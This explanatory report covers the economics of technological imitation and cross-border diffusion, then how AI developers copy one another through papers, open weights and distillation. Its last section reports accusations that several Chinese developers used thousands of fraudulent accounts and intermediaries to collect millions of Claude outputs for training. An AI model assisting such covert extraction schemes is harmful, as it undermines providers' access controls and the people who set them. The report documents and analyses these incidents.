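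Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, so those figures are based on actual imitations. Nobody had yet copied the other 14, so the innovating companies estimated what imitation would take. Mansfield considered these estimates reliable, but they are guesses about other companies' costs and make up more than a quarter of a small sample.

The 34 real cases exclude products that rivals failed to copy or thought too hard to attempt, so they probably make copying look easier than it generally was. The innovators' figures may have the opposite bias. If they cover only products that reached the market, they leave out the money spent on abandoned projects, which an imitator also saves because it already knows which idea worked.

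Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traces much of the variation in cost to three things: the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, whether the product was a drug that needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether it was a new use for a material that another company had patented. The research share matters because a rival can shorten the research once it knows what works, but it still has to equip a factory and find customers.

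### Answers from 130 lines of business

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) received questionnaires from a much larger group, 650 people in 130 lines of business, all at companies that did research. They asked what it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a percentage of the competitor's spending on research and development (R&D), and how long it would take. The questions were not about particular products, and both required the duplicate to be good enough to have a significant impact on the market.

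They took the median answer in each line of business. The table shows the middle result for new products and the number of lines of business in which copying would cost more than the original R&D or couldn't be done in time to matter.

| New product | Cost of copying, as a share of the innovator's R&D | Time to copy | More expensive than the original, or impossible in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 1–3 years | 42 of 127 |
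| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 11 of 127 |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 11 of 127 |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 6–12 months | 5 of 127 |

Most of these ranges are close to Mansfield's average of 0.65, but the cost of imitation rises with the importance of the innovation. Most products chosen at random are ordinary, so 0.65 is probably too low for a major innovation. The respondents also thought that few companies could copy a major innovation, usually three to five, compared with six to ten for a typical one.

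The survey is noisy because it records opinions about typical cases. People in the same industry disagreed so much about costs that Levin and colleagues couldn't establish real differences between industries by their strictest test. They could for copying times, in all but one category. Their sample also left out companies without publicly traded shares, so it included few start-ups.

Levin and colleagues also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how well various methods protect the profits from an innovation. For new products, lead time scored 5.4 and patents scored 4.3. For new production processes, which are easier to hide, lead time scored 5.1, secrecy 4.3 and patents 3.5. Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most respondents thought product patents worked better than any other method.

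The value of lead time was almost unrelated to the time and cost of copying. Levin and colleagues think this makes sense, because a head start can be profitable even when rivals copy quickly and cheaply. Scherer (2015) lists some of the reasons in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*. Customers may keep preferring the first brand, and in industries such as aircraft and semiconductors the first company's costs fall as it gains production experience.

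### What patents don't disclose

Patents added little to the cost of copying most of Mansfield's products. Of the 33 products for which he had estimates, a patent raised the cost of copying by less than 20% for 23 and at least doubled it for six. The effect was largest in drugs, where the median increase was about 30%, compared with about 7% in electronics and machinery, because a rival can often work out a drug's composition quickly and cheaply. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction.

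Know-how was often a bigger obstacle. When copying cost as much as the original, the reason in many cases was that the innovator knew more than its rivals about the technology from specialized experience developing and making related products, not that the imitation was a better product. Patents don't contain that kind of knowledge, and rivals have trouble getting it any other way, at least for some time.

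A patent can even make copying easier, because it discloses information that the innovator could otherwise have kept secret. According to the companies, a patent would have had this effect for two of Mansfield's unpatented products. In a survey by Levin and colleagues, respondents in up to 14 lines of business, depending on the type of innovation, reported that patents made copying cheaper or faster.

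Complex products can be expensive to copy whether or not they have patents. Levin and colleagues give guided missiles and several types of industrial machinery as examples, and suggest that such products are hard to reverse-engineer, or take apart to work out how they were made. Scherer's example is a new airliner, which may take a second company as much money and time to develop as it took the first.

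Passing on know-how costs money even when its owner is willing to share it. *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) studied companies that moved a manufacturing technology between plants in different countries. Teece defined the cost of transfer as the value of all the resources needed to make the move succeed. If blueprints were enough, that cost would be close to zero. A rival without the owner's help would presumably have to spend more.

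An imitator also has to understand the product it is copying. When Levin and colleagues asked how companies learn about a competitor's new product, independent R&D scored highest, at 5.0 out of 7, ahead of reverse engineering (4.8), licensing (4.6), hiring the competitor's researchers (4.1) and reading its patents (4.0). Economists call the ability to understand and use outside knowledge absorptive capacity, and companies build it partly by doing their own research.

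All the imitation in Mansfield's study was legal. A company that steals designs or ignores patents might save more than these ratios suggest.

### Japanese and American companies

Some companies are better than others at using outside technology. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, compared 30 American companies with 30 Japanese ones of similar size in the same industries. Each company reported the average time and money it spent on products it introduced between 1975 and 1985, with separate figures for products based on its own technology and those based on outside technology.

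The Japanese companies spent about 50% less money and 25% less time on products that used outside technology than on those that used their own. The American companies spent almost as much time and money on products that used outside technology as on those that used their own. The Japanese and American companies did not differ significantly in the time and money they spent on products that used their own technology.

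This seems to conflict with the 1981 study, in which companies from the northeastern United States copied products at about two-thirds of the original cost, but the two studies made different comparisons. In 1981, Mansfield and his colleagues compared an imitator with the company that had created the same product. In 1988, Mansfield compared two groups of products from the same company, and not every product that uses outside technology is a copy.

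Much of the Japanese advantage came after development, in bringing the product to market. Japanese companies were more likely to change the product technically and make it much cheaper to produce, while American companies spent heavily on marketing. For new products in general, American companies spent 17% of the cost on initial marketing and 23% on tooling, equipment and factories, compared with 8% and 44% for Japanese companies.

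The American breakdown also suggests where imitators save money. Applied research, specifications and prototypes accounted for 43% of the cost of a new product, and equipment and the start of production and marketing for the other 57%. An imitator that saved nothing on the 57% would have to cut the 43% by about four-fifths to reach the average cost ratio of 0.65. Respondents to Levin and colleagues' survey rarely reported such large savings on R&D. Even for typical unpatented products, copying cost less than 25% of the innovator's R&D in only nine of 127 lines of business. So imitators probably saved on equipment and marketing too, unless the respondents counted factories as part of the cost of copying.

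Either way, these ratios come from industries in which an imitator needed its own factory, so they may not hold for products whose cost is mostly research, or for anything a company can copy without building a plant.

A separate survey of 50 Japanese and 75 American companies shows that the answers can depend on who gives them. The Japanese companies reported that American companies took 18% longer than Japanese ones to develop and introduce new products and processes, while the American companies put the difference at only 6%. Mansfield notes that executives sometimes had to judge their rivals' times and costs. The 60 companies in the matched comparison reported only their own.

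### The delay before copying starts

An imitation time ratio of 0.70 doesn't mean that the imitator is 70% of the innovator's development time behind. The imitator's clock starts when it begins work, and it may begin long after the innovator's launch. As Scherer points out, rivals first have to recognize that an innovation is worth copying, and then develop their own version. A simple model adds the two periods:

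lag = d + r × T

Here T is the innovator's development time, r is the imitation time ratio, and d is the time from the innovator's launch until the rival starts copying. The lag is the time between the innovator's launch and the rival's.

The best evidence on the delay comes from another Mansfield study, published in 1985, of 100 American companies. Mansfield found that rivals generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year, and learned of a decision to develop one within about 12 to 18 months. If development takes longer than that, a rival can start copying before the original is on sale, which makes d negative.

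Using an idea takes longer than finding out about it, however. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* estimates how long ideas take to spread between companies by tracking citations, which show that someone has used an idea in later work. The most common lags are 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for science.

Suppose a company spends three years developing a new machine tool. The lag depends on when a rival starts and how quickly it works:

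| Rival starts copying | Time ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year after launch | 0.7 | 3.1 years |
| 1 year after launch | 0.4 | 2.2 years |
| 1 year after launch | 1.0 | 4.0 years |
| On launch day | 0.7 | 2.1 years |
| 18 months before launch | 0.7 | 0.6 years |

The last lag is probably too short, since a rival can't take apart a machine that isn't on sale yet. If starting early raised the time ratio to 1, the lag would be 1.5 years, still less than half the lag of a rival that starts a year after launch and copies at the average speed. In this example, the starting date matters more than the time ratio. Starting 18 months before launch instead of a year after it shortens the lag by 2.5 years, while cutting the time ratio from 1.0 to 0.4 shortens it by 1.8 years.

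The time ratio also depends partly on how much the imitator spends. Teece (2008), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated from 20 projects that companies could set up factories abroad with American technology faster if they paid more. An imitator can probably also pay to go faster. This is compatible with Mansfield's finding that products that were cheap to copy also tended to be quick to copy, because some products are easier to copy than others, but copying any one of them faster than usual costs extra.

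Copying faster than the leader invents doesn't by itself close the gap. Suppose the innovator launches a new generation of the machine every three years, and the rival starts copying each one a year after its launch. With a time ratio of 0.7, each copy takes 2.1 years, so the rival finishes before it is due to start the next one but always launches 3.1 years after the innovator. If the ratio is 1.2 and the rival can work on only one copy at a time, it falls about seven months further behind with every generation. To trail by less, it has to start earlier, copy faster or invent something itself.

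Faster progress by the innovator shortens the rival's lag in years but can lengthen it in generations. If the innovator took a year to develop each machine and launched one every year, and the rival still needed a year to start copying, the lag would be 1.7 years. That is nearly two generations, compared with about one when each generation takes three years.

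## How fast does technology cross borders, and do followers catch up?

One country can trail another by adopting a technology later or by using it less once adopted. Economists have measured both over two centuries. The delays have shrunk a great deal, but the difference in use has grown for most technologies.

### Adoption lags since 1800

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated it in 166 countries for 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to personal computers and the internet. The average lag was 45 years. They calculated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

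Data on a technology often begin long after it arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn, in a 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred the starting date from the way its use grew. Use rises steeply at first and then settles into a steadier trend, so a curve that is still bending sharply points to a recent start. They took the shape of the curve from American data and looked for the starting date that best fitted each of the other countries. For steam and motor ships, counting from a patent of 1788, the lag was 25 years in the United States, 80 in Argentina, 113 in Japan and 171 in Nigeria.

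The method gave usable estimates for 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. Most of the others implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented, usually because the data were noisy or started too late. A few very long lags also pull up the average, which was 47 years in the draft, compared with a median of 35.

Newer technologies spread faster. For each decade later a technology was invented, countries adopted it an average of 4.3 years sooner after its invention. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after it, so computers and postwar globalization did not start it.

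Countries that adopt technology late can catch up. Japan took up steamships about as late as Latin America did, and in 1870 its income per person was 42% of the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It adopted the main technologies of the twentieth century sooner than most of the OECD, and by 1980 its income per person was 26% above the average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted older technologies later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they took up those invented since 1950 about as fast as the OECD. These cases don't show that faster adoption caused growth, since a growing country can also afford new technology sooner.

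Adoption lags differ from capability lags because a country can adopt a technology by buying it. Japan, for example, could run steamships without having invented them. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes a measure closer to the backward-looking lag, which is how many years ago the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind. This is still a lag in use rather than in capability. Use of generative AI crossed borders almost at once, as the American share of worldwide traffic fell from over 70% at launch to about 25% within a month, but very few of the countries that adopted it could have built such a model.

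### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrived in a country from how intensively the country used it, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of a technology's use over time, later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. The estimates of intensity account for richer countries buying more of everything.

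The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanized spindles to six for the internet. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri then fitted trend lines to see how both gaps depended on the year of invention. The lines give these typical values:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to the West |
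|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

For a technology from 1820, non-Western countries were 42 years behind the West. For one from 1980, they were less than four years behind but used it only a quarter as much. The year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity of use, so individual technologies differ widely from the trend. The downward trend in intensity still held in every alternative version of the analysis Comin and Mestieri tried.

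Differences in when technologies arrive and how much they are used help explain why incomes diverged. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of these differences into a growth model, it reproduced three-quarters of the increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and light use explains much of it in the twentieth.

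Other evidence looks more favorable to followers. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This is compatible with the table because the study follows each technology over time, while the table compares old technologies with new ones. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found that the gap in intensity has started to close for those invented since 1990. They estimate that developing countries use 4G mobile networks 35% more intensively than advanced countries do.

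That last result is weak evidence that followers catch up in using technology. The data include only three technologies since 1990, all generations of mobile network, and the figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

### Why a lag can settle at a fixed length

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) gives the simplest account of a stable lag. It examines the gap between the best technology known and the technology businesses use, with evidence from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted new methods sooner. Later economists applied the paper's equation to a leading country and a follower.

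Call the leader's level of technology T and the follower's level A. The leader's level grows at a steady rate g. At every moment the follower closes part of the gap, at a rate φ that depends on its ability to learn:

rate of change of A = φ × (T − A)

What matters is the follower's share of the frontier, a = A/T. Copying raises this share by φ(1 − a) a year, and the leader's progress lowers it by g × a. If the share is small, copying wins and the share rises. If it is large, the leader's progress wins and the share falls. It stops changing when the two are equal:

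a = φ / (φ + g)

The follower then grows exactly as fast as the leader and stays at the same fraction of the leader's level. The backward-looking lag follows from this share. Going back L years divides the leader's level by e^(gL), which must equal 1/a, so

L = ln(1 + g/φ) / g

We can apply this to AI by treating effective compute as the level of technology. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which corresponds to g = 2.7. Epoch AI's average lag for China was seven months, or 0.583 years, so gL is 1.575. The leader is then at e^1.575 = 4.83 times the follower's level, which puts the follower at 21% of the frontier. This makes g/φ 3.83 and φ about 0.7. At that rate, a follower would close half of the remaining gap in a year if the leader stood still. With the slower 12.3-fold growth used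 earlier to turn compute ratios into lags, φ would be 0.76 and the follower would be at 23%.

This calculation assumes that the lag has settled, and it chooses φ to match the lag, so the match is no evidence for the model. Its use is in showing what happens when something changes:

| Case | g | φ | Lag | Follower's share of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.7 | 0.7 | 7 months | 21% |
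| Leader progresses twice as fast | 5.4 | 0.7 | 5 months | 12% |
| Leader progresses half as fast | 1.35 | 0.7 | 9.5 months | 34% |
| Follower copies twice as fast | 2.7 | 1.4 | 5 months | 34% |

When the frontier grows faster, the follower is fewer months behind but further below the leader's level. If the frontier's growth rate, g, doubles, the lag falls from seven months to about five, but the follower's level falls from 21% of the leader's to 12% because the leader advances so much more each month. The gap also widens by 37% on a logarithmic scale.

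If the follower learns to copy twice as fast, its lag also falls to about five months, and the follower rises to 34% of the frontier. We therefore can't tell from a drop in the lag from seven months to five whether the follower is gaining on the leader or losing ground unless we also know how fast the frontier is moving.

Oddly, the model predicts that a pause by the leader would slow the follower down. If the leader keeps advancing, the follower reaches today's frontier in seven months. If the leader stops, the follower is at only 47% of that frontier after seven months and 81% after two years. It never fully catches up, because all of its progress comes from copying and there is less and less left to copy.

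Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, add a term for the follower's own innovation. Suppose a follower's technology would grow 2.7-fold a year without any copying. A lag of seven months then implies a φ of only 0.44, and if the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in about a year and then overtake it. Today's lag is the same with or without this term, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a pause.

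### Is it an advantage to be behind?

In the Nelson-Phelps equation, a follower's growth rate rises with its distance from the leader. The usual source for this idea is the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who argued in work collected in 1962 that backward countries could industrialize quickly by borrowing technology that others had spent decades developing. In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) explained that followers converge on leaders because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range, as Mansfield found for most of his 48 products. Copying tends to get more expensive as followers approach the frontier, so their growth slows.

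The advantage need not keep growing with distance. Benhabib and Spiegel compare the Nelson-Phelps equation with a logistic one, in which technology that is too far ahead is hard to use:

- Nelson-Phelps: follower's growth rate = φ × (T/A − 1)
- Logistic: follower's growth rate = c × (1 − A/T)

In the Nelson-Phelps version, a follower that is far enough behind can grow arbitrarily fast. In the logistic version, imitation alone can never make it grow faster than c, so if the leader's growth rate g is higher than c, the follower keeps falling further behind unless its own innovation makes up the difference.

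The Nelson-Phelps and logistic equations can fit the same starting point but predict very different outcomes. A follower at 21% of a frontier growing at g = 2.7 has a c of 3.4 in the logistic equation. If g doubled to 5.4, the Nelson-Phelps follower would settle five months behind the frontier, while the logistic follower would fall more than four months further behind every year, indefinitely. The logistic follower can't keep up once the frontier grows more than about 30-fold a year, twice the pace at g = 2.7.

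Benhabib and Spiegel tested the equations on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the logistic version fit the data better. That version implied that a country needed an average of at least 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

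A threshold of under two years of schooling has no direct bearing on countries that can train large AI models, and the test covered whole economies over decades. There may still be a limit on how fast countries can catch up in AI, but nobody knows where it would be.

### What a follower needs in order to copy

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained in 1990 why falling behind can make it harder to catch up. A company's ability to learn from others, which they called absorptive capacity, depends on what it already knows, so doing its own research both leads to new products and makes it better at learning from others. Knowledge also builds on itself, so a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may be unable to re-enter it later.

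In terms of the Nelson-Phelps equation, a follower has to pay for φ. If it cut its own research to save money, it would copy more slowly and settle further behind the frontier. Studies of countries support this. In an earlier paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended most on a country's human capital, type of government, openness to trade and adoption of earlier technologies. The effect of earlier adoption fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument closely, although adopting a technology takes less understanding than making one. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to another, which would be expected if the ability to absorb technology depends largely on the country rather than the technology.

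Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the advantage of backwardness has largely disappeared for advanced weapons. They compare Germany's imitation of the British battleship HMS Dreadnought with China's imitation of the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany was building ships to match the Dreadnought within a few years of its launch in 1906. China's J-20 entered service about 12 years after the F-22, even though China could draw on global markets and cyber espionage. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines because China had no comparable engine of its own.

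Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to imitate as they have become more complex. More of the knowledge needed to make them now comes from the experience of large organizations, and blueprints, stolen or not, don't contain it. Mansfield had found the same obstacle in ordinary industry.

Two cases can't establish that complexity caused the difference in copying speed. Germany in 1906 already had first-rate steel and engineering industries, so by Cohen and Levinthal's argument it should have copied the battleship quickly however complex it was. China started much further from the frontier in jet engines. The comparison does show that a determined imitator with a large budget and access to a rival's designs can still take more than a decade to catch up. Whether an AI model is more like the battleship or the fighter depends on how much of the skill behind it can be learned from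 papers, published weights and the model's own outputs.

### When the follower's costs match the leader's

Some economists reject the assumption that innovation is easier for followers. Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, assume that a follower's innovation costs are at least as high as the leader's and rise with distance. In their model, a company one step behind can innovate as cheaply as the leader, but a company two steps behind faces such high costs that it gives up. The leader therefore has a reason to race two steps ahead, after which it can also reduce its effort. In data on listed companies from 1962 to 2018, once a leader was clearly dominant, for example with more than half the market, its research effort fell as its advantage grew.

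Piazza and Zheng offer two reasons for the rising costs. One is patents, such as James Watt's patent on his steam engine, which kept other inventors' improved engines off the market for decades. Outside the drug industry, though, patents added little to the cost of copying in Mansfield's sample. The other reason, which applies more widely, is that knowledge may take longer to spread when the leader is further ahead. But in Piazza and Zheng's main model, followers try to leapfrog the leader and cannot retrace its steps a few months later. Their argument is therefore better suited to explaining why followers rarely overtake the leader than how long they trail it.

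The follower's speed can also affect the leader's. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that if technology spread instantly and for free, nobody would have a reason to pay for inventing it, so there must be some cost or delay in copying. *Uneven Firm Growth in a Globalized World* (Sui, 2025) models companies that watch rivals at home and abroad and try hardest when a rival is close. One of Sui's examples is OpenAI, which responded to pressure from DeepSeek's R1 by revealing more of how its o3-mini model reasons. In the model, a faster flow of knowledge out of the OECD can raise growth for a while and then slow it. Foreign competition cuts the profits from innovation, and larger foreign markets mostly help the companies that already dominate at home. Sui can only estimate the flow of knowledge indirectly, from the shrinking productivity lead of OECD countries, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

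If copying slows the leader, a higher φ lowers g, and the lag becomes an even poorer guide. In an extreme case where the follower copies twice as fast and the leader's progress halves as a result, the lag only falls from seven months to six, but the follower rises from 21% of the frontier to 51%.

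## How do AI developers copy each other, and what does copying save?

AI developers learn from one another by reading papers, downloading open weights, hiring each other's staff, finding out that a method works, and training on the outputs of stronger models. Leaders can do all of these things as well as followers. As Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, copying narrows a gap in computing power only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. For example, if both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap is still tenfold.

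### Papers, staff and proof that a method works

Any developer can copy a method from a published paper. DeepSeek, for example, has published GRPO, a way of training models by trial and error, and MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Papers usually leave out the training data and failed experiments, so developers still have to get the method working on their own models.

People who change jobs take with them much of what papers omit, such as which experiments aren't worth repeating. Mansfield found that a lack of this know-how was often the main obstacle to copying. A new employer still needs the chips and data to use it, and researchers move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for France's Mistral, while many others have left universities for the richest companies. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much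 as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China may well lose more know-how than it gains when researchers move.

Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help developers copy it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon broke four minutes once Roger Bannister had done it. In its best example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs, and about seven months later a small academic team released RoseTTAFold. The team knew only the broad design of AlphaFold 2 and none of the details of its training. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took roughly half as much computing power to train.

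Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard informally that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to build its own. Lambert wrote that many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some had started work on large models only after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison, 2025). These companies also had DeepSeek's papers and weights, so their speed doesn't show how much its example alone helped.

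None of these channels removes the need for the follower's own training run.

### Open weights

Downloading a model's weights gives a company all of the model's abilities at once, but not the data or methods used to train it. A company that depends on downloaded models still can't build the next generation itself.

Open-weight models are also good sources for distillation. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, suggests that they may be easier to distill from than closed models because developers can modify them. He also argues that the best open models are now strong enough that developers no longer need access to Claude or GPT. If he is right, it will become harder to tell where a new model's abilities came from.

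### Two meanings of distillation

In the technical sense, which dates from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, distillation means training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Suppose a sentence begins "The parcel arrived", and the teacher gives "late" 60%, "early" 30% and "damaged" 10%. Training then minimizes

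loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every word in the vocabulary. The student learns from one example that "damaged" is possible but unlikely.

A customer of a closed model normally sees only the text. If the teacher writes "late", the student trains on that word alone:

loss = −log q("late")

The second formula gives the same result as the first when averaged over many samples from the teacher, but the student needs many more examples to learn what the full probabilities would have provided at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this loss of information as the main drawback of working through a developer's service. The advantage is that this method works with any model whose text a customer can read.

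Most people now call this second method "distillation", as do the Americans who accuse Chinese companies of it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert prefers to call it training on synthetic data, which he considers perhaps the most useful everyday method for improving a model. Developers routinely do it with their own models. A distilled model can sometimes outperform its teacher, at least until the next teacher is released. Claude Sonnet, for example, was for a while ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

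### What developers collect

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model's outputs in these stages:

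| What the developer collects | What it is for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tasks, scenarios and answers | New training data | All stages |
| Reasoning written out step by step | Examples to imitate | Pre-training, fine-tuning |
| Corrections to existing data | Removing duplicates, errors and poor text | Pre-training, fine-tuning |
| Grades for the student's attempts | Telling the student which attempts succeeded | Reinforcement learning |

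A strong grader matters most on hard tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether another model has translated a large codebase into a different programming language without breaking it.

The step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable, so many American developers hide it from customers or show only a summary. *The Distillation Game*, a paper from May 2026, tested its value by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The model solved 3.4% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K after training on only questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The benefit was much smaller on the harder MATH benchmark, where the model scored 12% to 16% after training on reasoning and 11% after training on answers alone. The untrained model scored under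 1% on GSM8K, so part of the gain there may have come from learning to write out its steps. The experiment doesn't show what a frontier developer would gain.

Copied text helps least in reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the model in training has to make its own attempts at the tasks, and generating them takes most of the compute at this stage. A stronger model can write the tasks and grade the attempts, but a follower still has to build the software for reinforcement learning and pay for the computing power. Lambert also warns that outputs from a particular teacher model sometimes make the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so using them well is a research problem.

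### How much distillation saves

DeepSeek provided the best public data in January 2025, when it used R1 to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The training set was small by the standards of the field, about 800,000 examples and 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results by size, counting only the parameters that a model uses for each token:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
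|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored about a third lower on GPQA's science questions. The smallest model scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Small models can store fewer facts, and distillation can't overcome that limit.

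The savings also depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score at least a hundredfold on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Distillation could therefore easily make up for a tenfold shortage of compute on MATH, but not fully on GPQA.

For abilities in general, Epoch AI relies on two other cases. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The smaller models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge.

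One of these cases measures training data and the other parameters, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that the saving is several-fold but probably less than tenfold. A developer that cared about only one narrow skill could save far more.

R1 looks like a counterexample, since Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1 (4 × 10²⁴ operations against 4 × 10²⁵). But the figure for o1 is a guess, and DeepSeek's own inventions account for some of the saving. DeepSeek also benefited from coming later. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model released four months after its rival needs about 30% less compute for the same result. Distillation would have to explain only the rest of the saving, and nobody has shown how much o1's outputs contributed to R1.

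### What the cost of the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's report on V3, the model on which it built R1, put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. This figure did much to spread the idea that imitation in AI is almost free. The US security agencies call it misleading because it omits the cost of training data that they allege DeepSeek extracted from American models.

Experiments, which take up most of AI companies' compute, are probably a much bigger omission. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Followers would need few experiments of their own if they could simply copy the leaders' results.

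In a hypothetical example, a leader spends $100 million on a final run and $400 million on experiments, while a follower spends $10 million and $90 million. The follower's final run costs a tenth as much as the leader's, but its whole program costs a fifth as much ($100 million against $500 million), so the imitation cost ratio is 0.2 rather than 0.1. Even the full-program figure is imperfect, because some of both companies' experiments are for later models, and a follower's may include original research.

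Followers may also save money by aiming lower. In *Open models recap*, Lambert reports that an engineer who works on Kimi said the company's costs are lower partly because it is trying to catch up rather than push the frontier. Florian Brand, speaking with Lambert, adds that Chinese developers have far fewer users, so less of their computing power goes to serving customers.

### How much of China's progress comes from American models?

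Chinese researchers have openly described some of their distillation. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

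The accusations concern much larger and covert operations. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so Chinese developers that want it have to go through intermediaries. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported a similar accusation against Alibaba in June, covering 28.8 million exchanges. Anthropic then published far higher totals in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

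| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

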